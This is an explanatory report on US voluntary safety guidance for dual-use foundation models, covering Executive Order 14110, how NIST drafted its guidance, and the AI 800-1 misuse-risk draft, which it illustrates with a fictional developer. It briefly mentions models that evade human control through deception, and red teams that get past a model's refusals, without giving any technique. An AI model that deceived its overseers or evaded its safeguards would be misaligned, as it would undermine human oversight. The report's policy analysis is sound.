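# Voluntary safety standards for dual-use foundation models: how they are made and whether they bind

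## The 2023 order and the models it covered

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI). An executive order is a directive from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. Section 4.1(a) of the order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, 270 days to write guidance for developers, meaning the companies and other organisations that train AI models and decide on their release. The section singled out "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is trained on a large amount of data and used for many different tasks. "Dual-use" is an older label for goods with both civilian and military applications.

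Section 4.1(a) did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance. The hope was that industry would turn this advice into its own standards.

### The assignment to NIST

In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) the assignment goes to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director and in coordination with the Secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security. It has two parts. Under the first, NIST had to "establish guidelines and best practices, with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". Biden's order listed three pieces of work under that heading:

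- a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's existing general guide to AI risk, for generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or video);
- a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, its guide to writing secure software, with added practices for generative AI and for dual-use foundation models;
- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, above all where the capability could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

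The second part concerned red-teaming, which is structured testing for flaws, usually by a dedicated team that attacks the system as an adversary would. NIST had to write guidelines to enable developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", to run such tests. As part of this work, it had to write guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of those models, and help make test environments available. This part of the order excluded AI inside national security systems. The 270-day deadline fell on 26 July 2024.

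Under Section 4.1(a), NIST was to write guidelines that would promote consensus standards, not the standards themselves. Industry was to agree on those elsewhere, but the section sets no deadline for that step and names no body to carry it out.

Other passages of the order use more binding language. In section 4.2 Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and directed the Commerce Department to "require" reports from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. They had to report their training activities, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and its results in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. The voluntary guidance would therefore shape a compulsory report, although the passage set no standard that a model had to meet. The department also had to "propose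 regulations" for cloud-computing providers with foreign customers. Section 4.3 directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's risk framework into guidelines for critical infrastructure, after which other officials would take steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". Agencies that fund life-science research had to require grantees, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that adhere to a screening framework. The drafters clearly knew several ways to give guidance some force, but for developers' safety practices they chose to use only the reporting duty.

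### The definition, clause by clause

Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model by several conditions, and a model has to meet them together.

The first few conditions concern how the developer trained the model and how large it is. The training data must be "broad", though the drafters did not specify how broad. The model "generally uses self-supervision", a training method that takes the correct answers from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. It must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers also called weights. The exact minimum is unclear and could be ten billion or twenty billion. The model must also be applicable across a wide range of contexts, which excludes a system that only reads X-rays or only plays chess.

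Then comes the condition that makes the model dual-use. It must perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that "pose a serious risk" to security, to the nation's economic security, or to public health or safety. Three examples follow:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
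- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as" make the list open-ended. A model that helped only trained virologists would not fit the first example, which is about non-experts, but it could still meet the general condition. The weapons and cyberattack examples suggest a person misusing the model, while in the example about evading human control, the model itself could be doing the deceiving.

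Under the last sentence of the definition, a model counts even if its developer builds in technical safeguards meant to stop users from using its dangerous capabilities.

The definition was an awkward trigger for a reporting duty because it depended on a model's capabilities, which nobody can know before testing. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the duty depended on computing power instead. It applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those as well. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little under twelve days. These thresholds belong only to the reporting rule, though they are sometimes mistaken for the definition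 itself.

### Three cases

A three-billion-parameter model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses would not meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, even if it were good at designing dangerous viruses. A model must meet every condition in the definition, and this one is too small, does only one kind of thing, and is arguably not trained on broad data. The reporting rule might still have covered it, because its threshold was a number of computing operations, not parameters. But the rule was addressed to companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", so a lawyer could have argued either way. The gap matters less for section 4.1(a), because the red-teaming guidelines were for AI developers in general and only "especially" for those with the largest models. The size floor is still the weakest part of the definition, because it is a proxy for capability that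 becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more out of smaller models.

The order's definition covers a large general-purpose model that could explain how to make a nerve agent, even if its developer has trained it to refuse and put filters around it. The definition depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. The practical reason is that users find ways round refusals and a developer can change its filters at any time. Government testers work on the same principle. In a release on its testing agreements, CAISI (as NIST's AI centre was then known) said that developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can examine the risks thoroughly. A developer who kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model would have a better claim to exemption, provided that nobody could easily put it back.

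That proviso decides the third case, the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run and alter the model. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and the centre completed an assessment of it, which it lists on the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Biden's order had lapsed by then, but the model is still a fair test of the order's definition. To apply it, an evaluator would have to consider GLM-5.2's size, its behaviour as released, and what users could turn it into by stripping out its refusals or training it further on a small set of specialised examples. If a modest effort yields a high level of dangerous skill, the original model is covered, and Z.ai could not avoid this by blaming whoever modified it. The answer depends on the word "easily", and the drafters did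 not say whether that means an afternoon's work by a hobbyist or a month's work by a skilled team.

### Standard, guideline, regulation, commitment

People in this field use the word "standard" for at least four things. In the strict sense, a standard is a published document of requirements or practices for common and repeated use. A standards body writes it under fixed rules on who takes part, who votes and who may appeal, and companies can ignore it unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published jointly in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

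A guideline is advice that an agency publishes on its own authority. The companies it addresses may comment on a draft but have no vote. A recent example from NIST is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The agency can also try to turn its work into a standard, but only a text that has come through a standards process counts as one. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one group in NIST's consortium of outside organisations is to develop "zero drafts", early texts that then enter a standards process led by the private sector.

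A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under authority from Congress, with penalties for breaking it. Regulations are sometimes called standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts AI with the car industry, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national safety "standards". Carmakers must follow these standards, so they are regulations in the sense used here.

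A commitment is a public promise by a named company, usually to a government and with no penalty for breaking it. In September 2026, AI companies signed such promises at the White House. They cover internal evaluations of models, independent outside audits and oversight by company boards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the commitments, the Associated Press reported.

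### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST, founded in 1901, is part of the Commerce Department. It maintains the national standards of measurement and keeps official time. A NIST witness testifying about its work called it "a non-regulatory agency". It cannot fine a developer or order one to hold back a model.

NIST's functions under the U.S. Code include advising government and industry on technical problems, and cooperating with industry and other governments in establishing "voluntary consensus standards". Congress also asked it to support "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" standards on cyber risks to critical infrastructure. The one exception to this voluntary approach is NIST's information-security standards, which the U.S. Code requires federal agencies, but not private AI developers, to use.

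NIST can only inform its parent, the Commerce Department, which has the power to coerce developers. In 2026 the department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes NIST's AI centre as only peripherally involved. The centre's head reportedly received the technical facts, and its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, with little influence on the decision. The article adds that nobody in government or at the companies has a legal obligation to listen to the centre.

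### After the order

The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), and President Donald Trump did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda, and directed two of Trump's advisers to review everything that agencies had done under them. Guidance that NIST had already published was not automatically withdrawn, but the order that had called for it was no longer in force. The unit responsible for much of this work, the US AI Safety Institute, stayed inside NIST but changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation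 (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence"; the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* includes the text of the order. By 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second renaming hardly changed its published mission, which still promises guidelines, best practices, "voluntary standards" and "voluntary agreements".

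When Lutnick announced the institute's first new name, the Commerce Department quoted him as saying that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Taken literally, this is odd, because the institute's guidance was advice that no developer had a legal duty to follow. But other sources can give advice force. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes an Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they adopt security controls such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Two questions therefore remain open about the kind of guidance Biden ordered: whether it is a consensus standard, given who drafted it and who had a say, and whether it binds developers, meaning that a developer who departs from it faces some consequence that it cannot simply decide to remove.

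## How NIST drafted guidance to a fixed deadline

For Biden's order, NIST used a procedure its staff had developed ten years earlier for cybersecurity. They put questions to the public, hold workshops, publish a draft, take comments and revise. For AI, the agency added a consortium of outside organisations. NIST's own staff write the text throughout, so the result is convened guidance, meaning guidance that an agency drafts itself after consulting companies, academics and civil society.

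### The Cybersecurity Framework, 2013–2014

On 12 February 2013 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13636, on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks and water systems. A bill on the same subject had failed in the Senate the year before. Obama gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework for managing cyber risk and one year to publish the final version. He also directed NIST to draw on voluntary consensus standards and industry practice as far as possible, and to hold a public review.

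Two weeks later NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone could answer its questions, and NIST received more than 200 responses, many of them from companies and trade associations. It published them together with its own analysis. Between April and November 2013 NIST held five workshops, in Washington, Pittsburgh, San Diego, Dallas and Raleigh. It circulated an outline before the San Diego workshop and a discussion draft before the one in Dallas. More than 3,000 people took part in the overall process.

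The 240-day deadline fell on 10 October 2013, during a government shutdown, and NIST published the preliminary version twelve days late. Comments were due by 13 December, and they changed the text, most visibly on privacy. The preliminary version had a long appendix on protecting privacy and civil liberties. Many companies objected to it, and NIST replaced it with a shorter, more general section. NIST published the final framework on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

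NIST was able to assemble the framework in a year because it largely organised security standards that already existed. In December 2014 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which gave NIST's work on the framework a basis in statute, so a later president could no longer end that work by cancelling Obama's order. NIST revised the framework in 2018 and again in 2024.

### The AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–2023

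In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021, Congress gave NIST two years to develop the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The act also required NIST to update the framework from time to time.

With a longer deadline, NIST started later, issuing its request for information in July 2021, almost seven months after the law took effect. It held a workshop in October and published a concept paper in December. It then published two full drafts, in March and August 2022, and held a workshop on each. It received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, about three and a half weeks after the two-year deadline, and faced no consequences for missing it.

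NIST used the extra year to write a second complete draft rather than to hold more workshops; it held three on AI, compared with five on cybersecurity. Commenters could see how NIST had handled their first round of remarks and could object again before the text was final. This was useful because the subject had few established standards.

### Biden's 270 days

The order of October 2023 set a much tighter schedule for several documents at once. NIST published its request for information on 21 December 2023 and asked for answers by 2 February 2024, 95 days after the order. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a later submission from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Schuett, Williams and colleagues mention that the centre had commented on NIST's assignments under the order and then on its draft about generative AI. An organisation with policy staff could therefore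 take part at every stage if it could meet the deadlines.

On 29 April 2024, 182 days after the executive order that set its deadline, NIST published four drafts and gave the public until 2 June to comment. The agency then had 54 days before the deadline to read the comments, revise the drafts and clear them for publication.

The consortium was meant to supply expertise during this work. The Commerce Department launched it in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It began with about 200 members and grew to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee in March 2026 put the number at more than 290. Members include state and local governments, non-profits, universities and large technology companies; MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New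 Members* names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

To join, an organisation signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, facilities, data or results for joint research. According to NIST's slides, the benefits of such agreements include access to private benchmarks (sets of test questions for AI models) and to proprietary data. The agreement lets a member take part in the research and communicate with NIST's staff, but gives it no vote on what NIST publishes.

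In 2024 the consortium's members worked in five groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. These subjects closely follow the tasks in Biden's order. FedScoop reported in 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it was unclear what the consortium had been doing. Without such records, readers can't compare the consortium's advice with the drafts that followed, as they can with public comments.

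On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the body the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National quoted the agency as saying that the change reflected "newly expanded goals", among them AI innovation and adoption. New members apply with a letter of interest, and NIST takes qualified organisations in the order in which they apply. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. The work now went to six task groups:

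- testing and evaluation, including early drafts for standards bodies;
- tools for assessing risks and impacts;
- gaps in the science of evaluation;
- the limitations of generative AI in intelligence analysis;
- templates for documenting data sets and models;
- chemical and biological security.

Only the last of these groups is mainly about the dangers that the 2023 order used to define a dual-use foundation model, and NIST said it was "restarting" that group. More groups followed, and by October 2026 they included Task Group 8, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). By then the body had also become the NIST SI Consortium, after the president's order to use the term "super intelligence".

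### What was ready on day 270

NIST released five items on 26 July 2024, the last day allowed. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), lists them as three final documents, one new draft and one software package.

| Publication | Subject | Draft in April 2024? | Status on 26 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, for generative AI | Yes | Final |
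| SP 800-218A | Companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | Yes | Final |
| AI 100-5 | Plan for US engagement in international AI standards | Yes | Final |
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse dual-use foundation models | No | First public draft |
| Dioptra | Open-source software for testing AI models against attacks | Not applicable | Released |

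The fourth April draft, on synthetic content, was still a draft in July and became final in November.

Two of the three final documents were companions to existing NIST frameworks, so the staff could reuse the earlier structure and vocabulary and add what was new about generative AI. AI 800-1 had no earlier framework to build on. It came from the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up only after the order, and developers themselves had been writing policies on the document's subject for only about a year. Both facts probably contributed to the delay, although NIST has not given a reason.

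As a result, the guidelines on misuse, the part of the assignment closest to the order's main concern, had no final text. National Law Review's *300 Days Since Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024), a law firm's review of what each agency had done by September 2024, lists the frameworks on generative AI and secure development as final but the misuse guidelines as still out for comment. Whether NIST had met the deadline depends on how one reads the order. Biden had told it to "establish" guidelines within 270 days, and a draft still open to corrections meets that requirement only partly at best.

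### The history of AI 800-1

The first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), names the US AI Safety Institute on its title page. The comment period ran for 45 days, to 9 September 2024. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded.

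Some commenters published their comments. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, called the draft "an important first step" and suggested changes that they thought would make the final version more useful to developers. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, said NIST "adopted many of our recommendations" in the next version. The second draft did have new material for developers of open models, but NIST's announcement lists the changes without crediting any of them to a particular commenter, and several groups may have asked for the same thing.

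NIST released that second draft on 15 January 2025. It was longer, with new appendices on measuring misuse risk and on cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and it covered other companies in the AI supply chain in more detail. The title page of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) names Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. On 20 January, Trump took office and revoked the order.

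Organisations nevertheless continued to send comments to NIST, which had asked for them by 15 March 2025, by email or through a public docket on the government's regulations website. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), for example, is dated 14 March. It offered NIST material from four of the institute's own studies, two of which had drawn on a working group of 20 people from AI laboratories, industry, universities and civil society.

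No final version of AI 800-1 appears to exist. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of the second consultation. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists only the second draft, but this is weak evidence because NIST last updated the page in January 2025. NIST's slides from March 2026 are stronger evidence. They cover its guidelines for AI evaluation (AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4) and announce others on the security of AI agents and on preventing distillation (training a new model on the outputs of someone else's), but they do not mention AI 800-1.

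NIST does not seem to have withdrawn the draft either. Developers can still follow it, but NIST asked for corrections and never said which ones it accepted.

### AI 800-2 and other drafts of 2026

The same unit, by then called CAISI, released another draft in the series, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The draft covers how to choose, run and report the results of automated benchmark evaluations, in which a computer gives a language model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. It is mainly for the technical staff who do this work at developers, companies that use AI and independent evaluators.

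NIST gave the public 60 days, until 31 March, to comment on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It asked, among other things, which practices were established and which were still emerging, a sensible question for an agency that wants its guidance to become the basis of a standard. The content came largely from CAISI's experience of testing models with leading American companies, so these companies had influenced the text before the public saw it.

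The record of the consultation is thinner than for AI 800-1. Commenters sent their comments by email, and CAISI said it did not plan to publish them but warned they might be subject to public disclosure. Someone who wants to know what a large developer asked for may have to file a records request.

A related NIST project, the Cyber AI Profile, drew a much bigger response. The profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on it in January 2026. In an essay for a later working session, NIST (2026) counted more than 1,400 comments. This figure is not directly comparable with the "more than 70 experts" for AI 800-1, since one submission can contain dozens of comments. Still, the profile was better placed to attract comments because it addresses every organisation that uses AI and builds on a framework that many of them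 already know, whereas few companies train a dual-use foundation model.

CAISI also issued a request for information on the security of AI agents, which drew about 400 submissions, and held a workshop to classify the ways agents use tools. NIST still used all the steps from 2013, but no longer in a fixed order. It could start with a draft and hold the workshop afterwards, or start with questions and have no draft for months.

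### The incident practices of October 2026

The quickest recent case is guidance on AI agents that take actions nobody asked for. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents while a developer is training or evaluating a model (NSA, 2026). The practices range from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. NIST's AI centre wrote them with the other two agencies.

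Public work on the subject had started five months earlier, at a workshop on 14 May. NIST's staff opened the day by presenting two planned lines of work, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction, and asked whether any other guidance was needed. The agenda lists speakers from Google, Amazon Web Services, the security company CrowdStrike, the AI Incident Database, Carnegie Mellon University and Japan's AI safety institute. It lists none from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it includes the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both belong. More than 400 people took part. NIST's staff chaired the sessions, and the agenda set aside one hour late in the afternoon for breakout groups.

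According to ExecutiveGov, members of the consortium's Task Group 8 then gave feedback on the practices. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. The companies most likely to have such an incident could therefore comment on the guidance before it came out. Their comments could help NIST, because they know what happens inside a training run and NIST mostly does not. They could also use their comments to soften the text, and outsiders cannot check whether they did. ExecutiveGov mentions no public draft or public comment period.

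NIST's report on the May workshop came out on 2 November, seventeen days after the practices. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the report, says the report covers stakeholders' views on current practice, gaps and responsibilities. The agencies had therefore already issued the practices before anyone could compare them with these views.

The report also describes NIST's plan to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cyber incidents. One part would deal with cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part with misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. These closely match the two lines of work that NIST had brought to the workshop in May. The participants may have agreed with the plan, or the one-day meeting may have been too short to change it.

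ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists proposals for common reporting formats, better preservation of evidence, and contract terms requiring vendors to notify customers of incidents. NIST plans to set up a standing community of interest to continue the discussion. According to MeriTalk, NIST has set no deadlines for any of this.

### What the deadlines changed

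NIST publishes a first text sooner when its deadline is short. It issued its request for information two weeks after Obama's order and about seven weeks after Biden's, but took nearly seven months when Congress allowed two years. A short deadline also leaves less time for discussion. The public had 34 days to comment on the four drafts of April 2024, and the drafts that became final in July had no second round of comment, unlike the AI Risk Management Framework.

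A fixed deadline favours extensions of existing guidance over new subjects, because staff finish what they already know how to write. Without its deadline, NIST might not have produced a draft of AI 800-1 in 2024, so the deadline alone is not to blame for what happened to the document. But the way Biden set the deadline made it easier to leave the work unfinished. Obama had given NIST one date for a preliminary version and another for the final one, while Biden gave it only one date. Once the draft was out on day 270, the order set no later date for completing it.

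NIST's final guidelines outlasted the order after the change of government. But someone had to decide to continue work on drafts such as AI 800-1, and the new administration had other priorities for the institute. If NIST had published a final version of AI 800-1 in the last weeks of Biden's term, it would probably have stayed on the website as a voluntary document that the new leadership did not much like.

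Biden's larger aim of consensus standards was even further from being met. By March 2026, more than two years after the order, NIST had released only outlines of two "zero drafts" for standards bodies, on testing AI systems and on documenting data sets and models.

Guidance required by statute is better protected than guidance required only by executive order, but the statute protects the task of writing it, not its content. Trump could not revoke the AI Risk Management Framework by cancelling an executive order, because Congress had asked for it. But the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework among its coming publications.

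## What the draft guidance on misuse risk asks of developers

The second draft of NIST AI 800-1, the latest version, covers only the risk that someone will deliberately use a foundation model to harm public safety or national security. Its examples include developing weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and generating sexual abuse images of children. The draft has seven objectives and twenty practices for reaching them. For each practice, NIST recommends ways to carry it out and lists records that could show whether the developer did so.

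The guidance is voluntary, and NIST calls the practices examples. A developer can use its own method instead, but NIST suggests that the developer keep similar records and explain why the method works at least as well.

Suppose a fictional company called Tarn is planning a new language model. Its current model gives novices a little help with a dangerous laboratory task, and its engineers expect the new one to give more.

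### Before training

Objective 1 is to identify potential misuse. NIST recommends starting with a forecast based on "proxy models", which are models already in use that resemble the planned one. The more the new model differs from its proxies, the less certain the forecast. A developer with an uncertain forecast should consider testing more often during training and planning for more safeguards.

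The developer then writes threat profiles. Each one names a possible attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks the model would help with, and the harm itself. The developer estimates how likely and how bad each harm would be, taking into account how many attackers there may be, what they want, what tools they already have, and physical obstacles such as access to materials.

Tarn can use its current model as the obvious proxy. It writes one profile for a lone novice and another for an organised group with trained staff and a laboratory. In an appendix on chemical and biological risks, NIST points out that some attackers have a good chance of success without a model, so a model adds less risk in their case. Tarn therefore concentrates on the novice. Its model could explain why an experiment failed but could not supply the equipment. Tarn has little idea how many people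 would attempt the task. NIST suggests working with government agencies, which know more about threats.

Tarn records its proxies and the expected differences, the threat profiles it chose and why, and a risk assessment for each profile. Where the data exist, it also compares its past predictions with what happened. NIST defines risk as a composite of a harm's probability and magnitude, but gives no formula for combining the two and accepts both qualitative and numerical estimates.

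Objective 2 is planning. The developer matches each expected capability to the safeguards that capability would need, then draws up a plan with resources, timelines and steps to take if the safeguards prove too weak. It should weigh the costs and benefits of the safeguards and consider the risk in light of its own "risk tolerances". Its records should include the criteria it used to choose safeguards and an argument that those safeguards are adequate.

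Tarn's managers decide to use their full set of safeguards if the new model raises the share of novices who can do a harmless version of the task by more than ten percentage points over what existing tools allow. The safeguards are training the model to refuse, blocking dangerous requests with a filter, and restricting access. Tarn chose the ten-point threshold itself, and NIST would not have objected to two or thirty.

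Objective 3 is to protect the model from unauthorised access, "if necessary". It is necessary for Tarn, because a thief with the weights could remove the model's refusals and run it without the filter. NIST recommends assessing the threat from outsiders and employees, hiring people to attempt a break-in, limiting who can access the weights, and considering a rule that two people must act together to use them. The records for this objective are summaries of the evidence on theft risk and of the security measures.

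This objective includes one of the firmest recommendations in the draft. A developer that relies on keeping a model confidential should develop it only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access, though the developer decides what counts as sufficient. If it learns that the risk has risen, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control.

### Measuring the risk

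Under Objective 4, the developer tests both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to more expensive and precise tests. Evaluators should try to get the model's best performance by rewording prompts, adding software tools or training it further. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should account for that when interpreting the results.

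Developers should also avoid testing a model on material from its training data, since it can score well from memory. Small choices in the test set-up can affect scores too. In its comments on the first draft, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI research institute, cited a study in which changing the format of prompts moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. It advised treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

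Tarn's model does better than its predecessor on a written quiz about laboratory work, so Tarn pays for an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. The study recruits 300 novices, divides them into three equal groups and gives them a harmless task with similar steps. Of the 100 people in each group, 10 succeed with only a search engine, 20 with the best models already on the market, and 35 with Tarn's new model.

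The increase over existing tools is 15 points, above Tarn's limit of ten. But with groups of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 points, so the true figure could easily be below ten. To narrow the margin to five points either way, Tarn would need about 600 people in each group. NIST's appendix on chemical and biological risks recommends samples large enough to rule out worrying effects, and close attention to the best performers, who may be dangerous even if the average gain is small, but it does not give a sample size or a confidence level. Tarn decides to treat the model as over the limit.

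The second practice is to have a red team attack the safeguards. NIST says the team needs a clear goal, a measure of success, and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the team works on a substitute task, that task should be no harder than the real one, because failing at a harder task would prove little. The developer should compare the team's time and resources with those of an attacker, and consider making the team's job easier to make up for any gap. The developer should also record the team's goal, members, resources, access and time, and a summary of the results.

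Tarn gives six specialists two weeks to get useful help from the model despite its refusals, and they succeed on the ninth day. Tarn strengthens its filter and repeats the exercise, and this time the team fails. A real attacker might have six months, so Tarn can't conclude that the filter would stop them.

### Deciding on release

Under Objective 5, the developer uses these findings to put in place safeguards proportionate to the risk, obtains evidence that the safeguards work before relying on them, and assesses the remaining risk for each way of releasing the model. If the developer cannot manage that risk adequately, NIST recommends deciding whether to change or delay the release. The developer should also consider leaving a "margin of safety", since attackers may find new techniques after the release. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or less certain.

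Tarn considers publishing the weights, opening the model to any paying customer through an online service, or offering that service only to customers it has vetted. Publishing the weights would make the filter useless, since anyone could run the model without it. Because the red team's second attempt was short, Tarn decides to offer the service only to vetted customers and plans to review the decision after three months.

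Tarn records its safeguards, the evidence for them, the level of access and the risks it has assessed. It also has to explain why it decided the risk was adequately managed, including that the risk was within its own tolerances. A rival with identical results could decide to tolerate a 15-point increase, open the model to everyone, record that decision and follow the draft just as well as Tarn. NIST's draft lists the steps to take before a release and the records to keep, but it doesn't set a test result at which a developer must hold a model back.

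### After release

NIST recommends five practices under Objective 6. Developers should monitor for misuse while protecting users' privacy, prepare a response to incidents, and give employees and the public a way to report problems. They should also publicly promise not to sue outside safety researchers or restrict their accounts if the researchers act in good faith, and they should pay people who find flaws. For each practice, developers should keep a short document, such as a summary of their monitoring methods, their policy on reported flaws or the terms of their payments.

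In the second month, Tarn finds through its monitoring that several accounts are asking for the same steps the red team used on its ninth day. Tarn suspends them, strengthens the filter again and revises its threat profile. It also has to decide whether its first estimate of the number of attackers was too low.

Objective 7 covers disclosure. The developer regularly publishes a transparency report on its tests, safeguards and decision-making, leaving out details that would endanger the public or defeat the safeguards. It shares more detailed information with other companies in the supply chain "as appropriate", and reports confirmed misuse to outside parties such as incident databases. Besides the public report, it keeps a summary of who receives the more detailed information and a description of how it reports incidents. If Tarn decides that its uplift study is too sensitive to publish,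 it can send the study only to the national security authorities, an option NIST mentions for sensitive records.

### How the second draft differs from the first

NIST's announcement of the second draft does not mention several places where the agency had softened its recommendations:

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile and record it | Consider the risk in the context of the organisation's tolerances |
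| Red teams | Rely on external experts independent of the developer | Consider independence as one factor among several |
| Release | Go ahead only where misuse risk is adequately managed; otherwise consider changing, delaying or cancelling | If the risk cannot be adequately managed, consider changing or delaying |
| Who receives detailed risk information | Independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | Other developers and companies in the supply chain, to advance the science of AI safety |

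Not all commenters had pushed in this direction. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group that belongs to NIST's consortium, called the second draft "a marked improvement" but wanted more use of independent experts, arguing that a developer's employees have a strong interest in how a risk assessment turns out. It asked NIST to recommend that developers use outsiders for threat profiles, test design and red teams, including social scientists, who know more than engineers about how criminals behave.

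### Thresholds

In the first draft, NIST told developers to choose their own risk thresholds and release a model only if its risk was within them. Neither draft contains a risk level set by NIST. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objected to basing release decisions on risk thresholds because estimates of the probability and severity of harm were still too unreliable. They preferred capability thresholds, which a developer can test more reliably. Under a capability threshold, such as Tarn's ten-point rule, the developer releases a model only if it lacks a certain dangerous capability or has adequate safeguards against it. Estimates of risk would still help a company decide where to set its capability threshold.

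NIST partly addressed this objection by removing the instruction to set risk thresholds, but it did not replace them with capability thresholds. The closest equivalent in the second draft is the advice to match capabilities to safeguards. This left a gap, because developers should record that a release was within their tolerances, but none of the practices includes writing those tolerances down beforehand.

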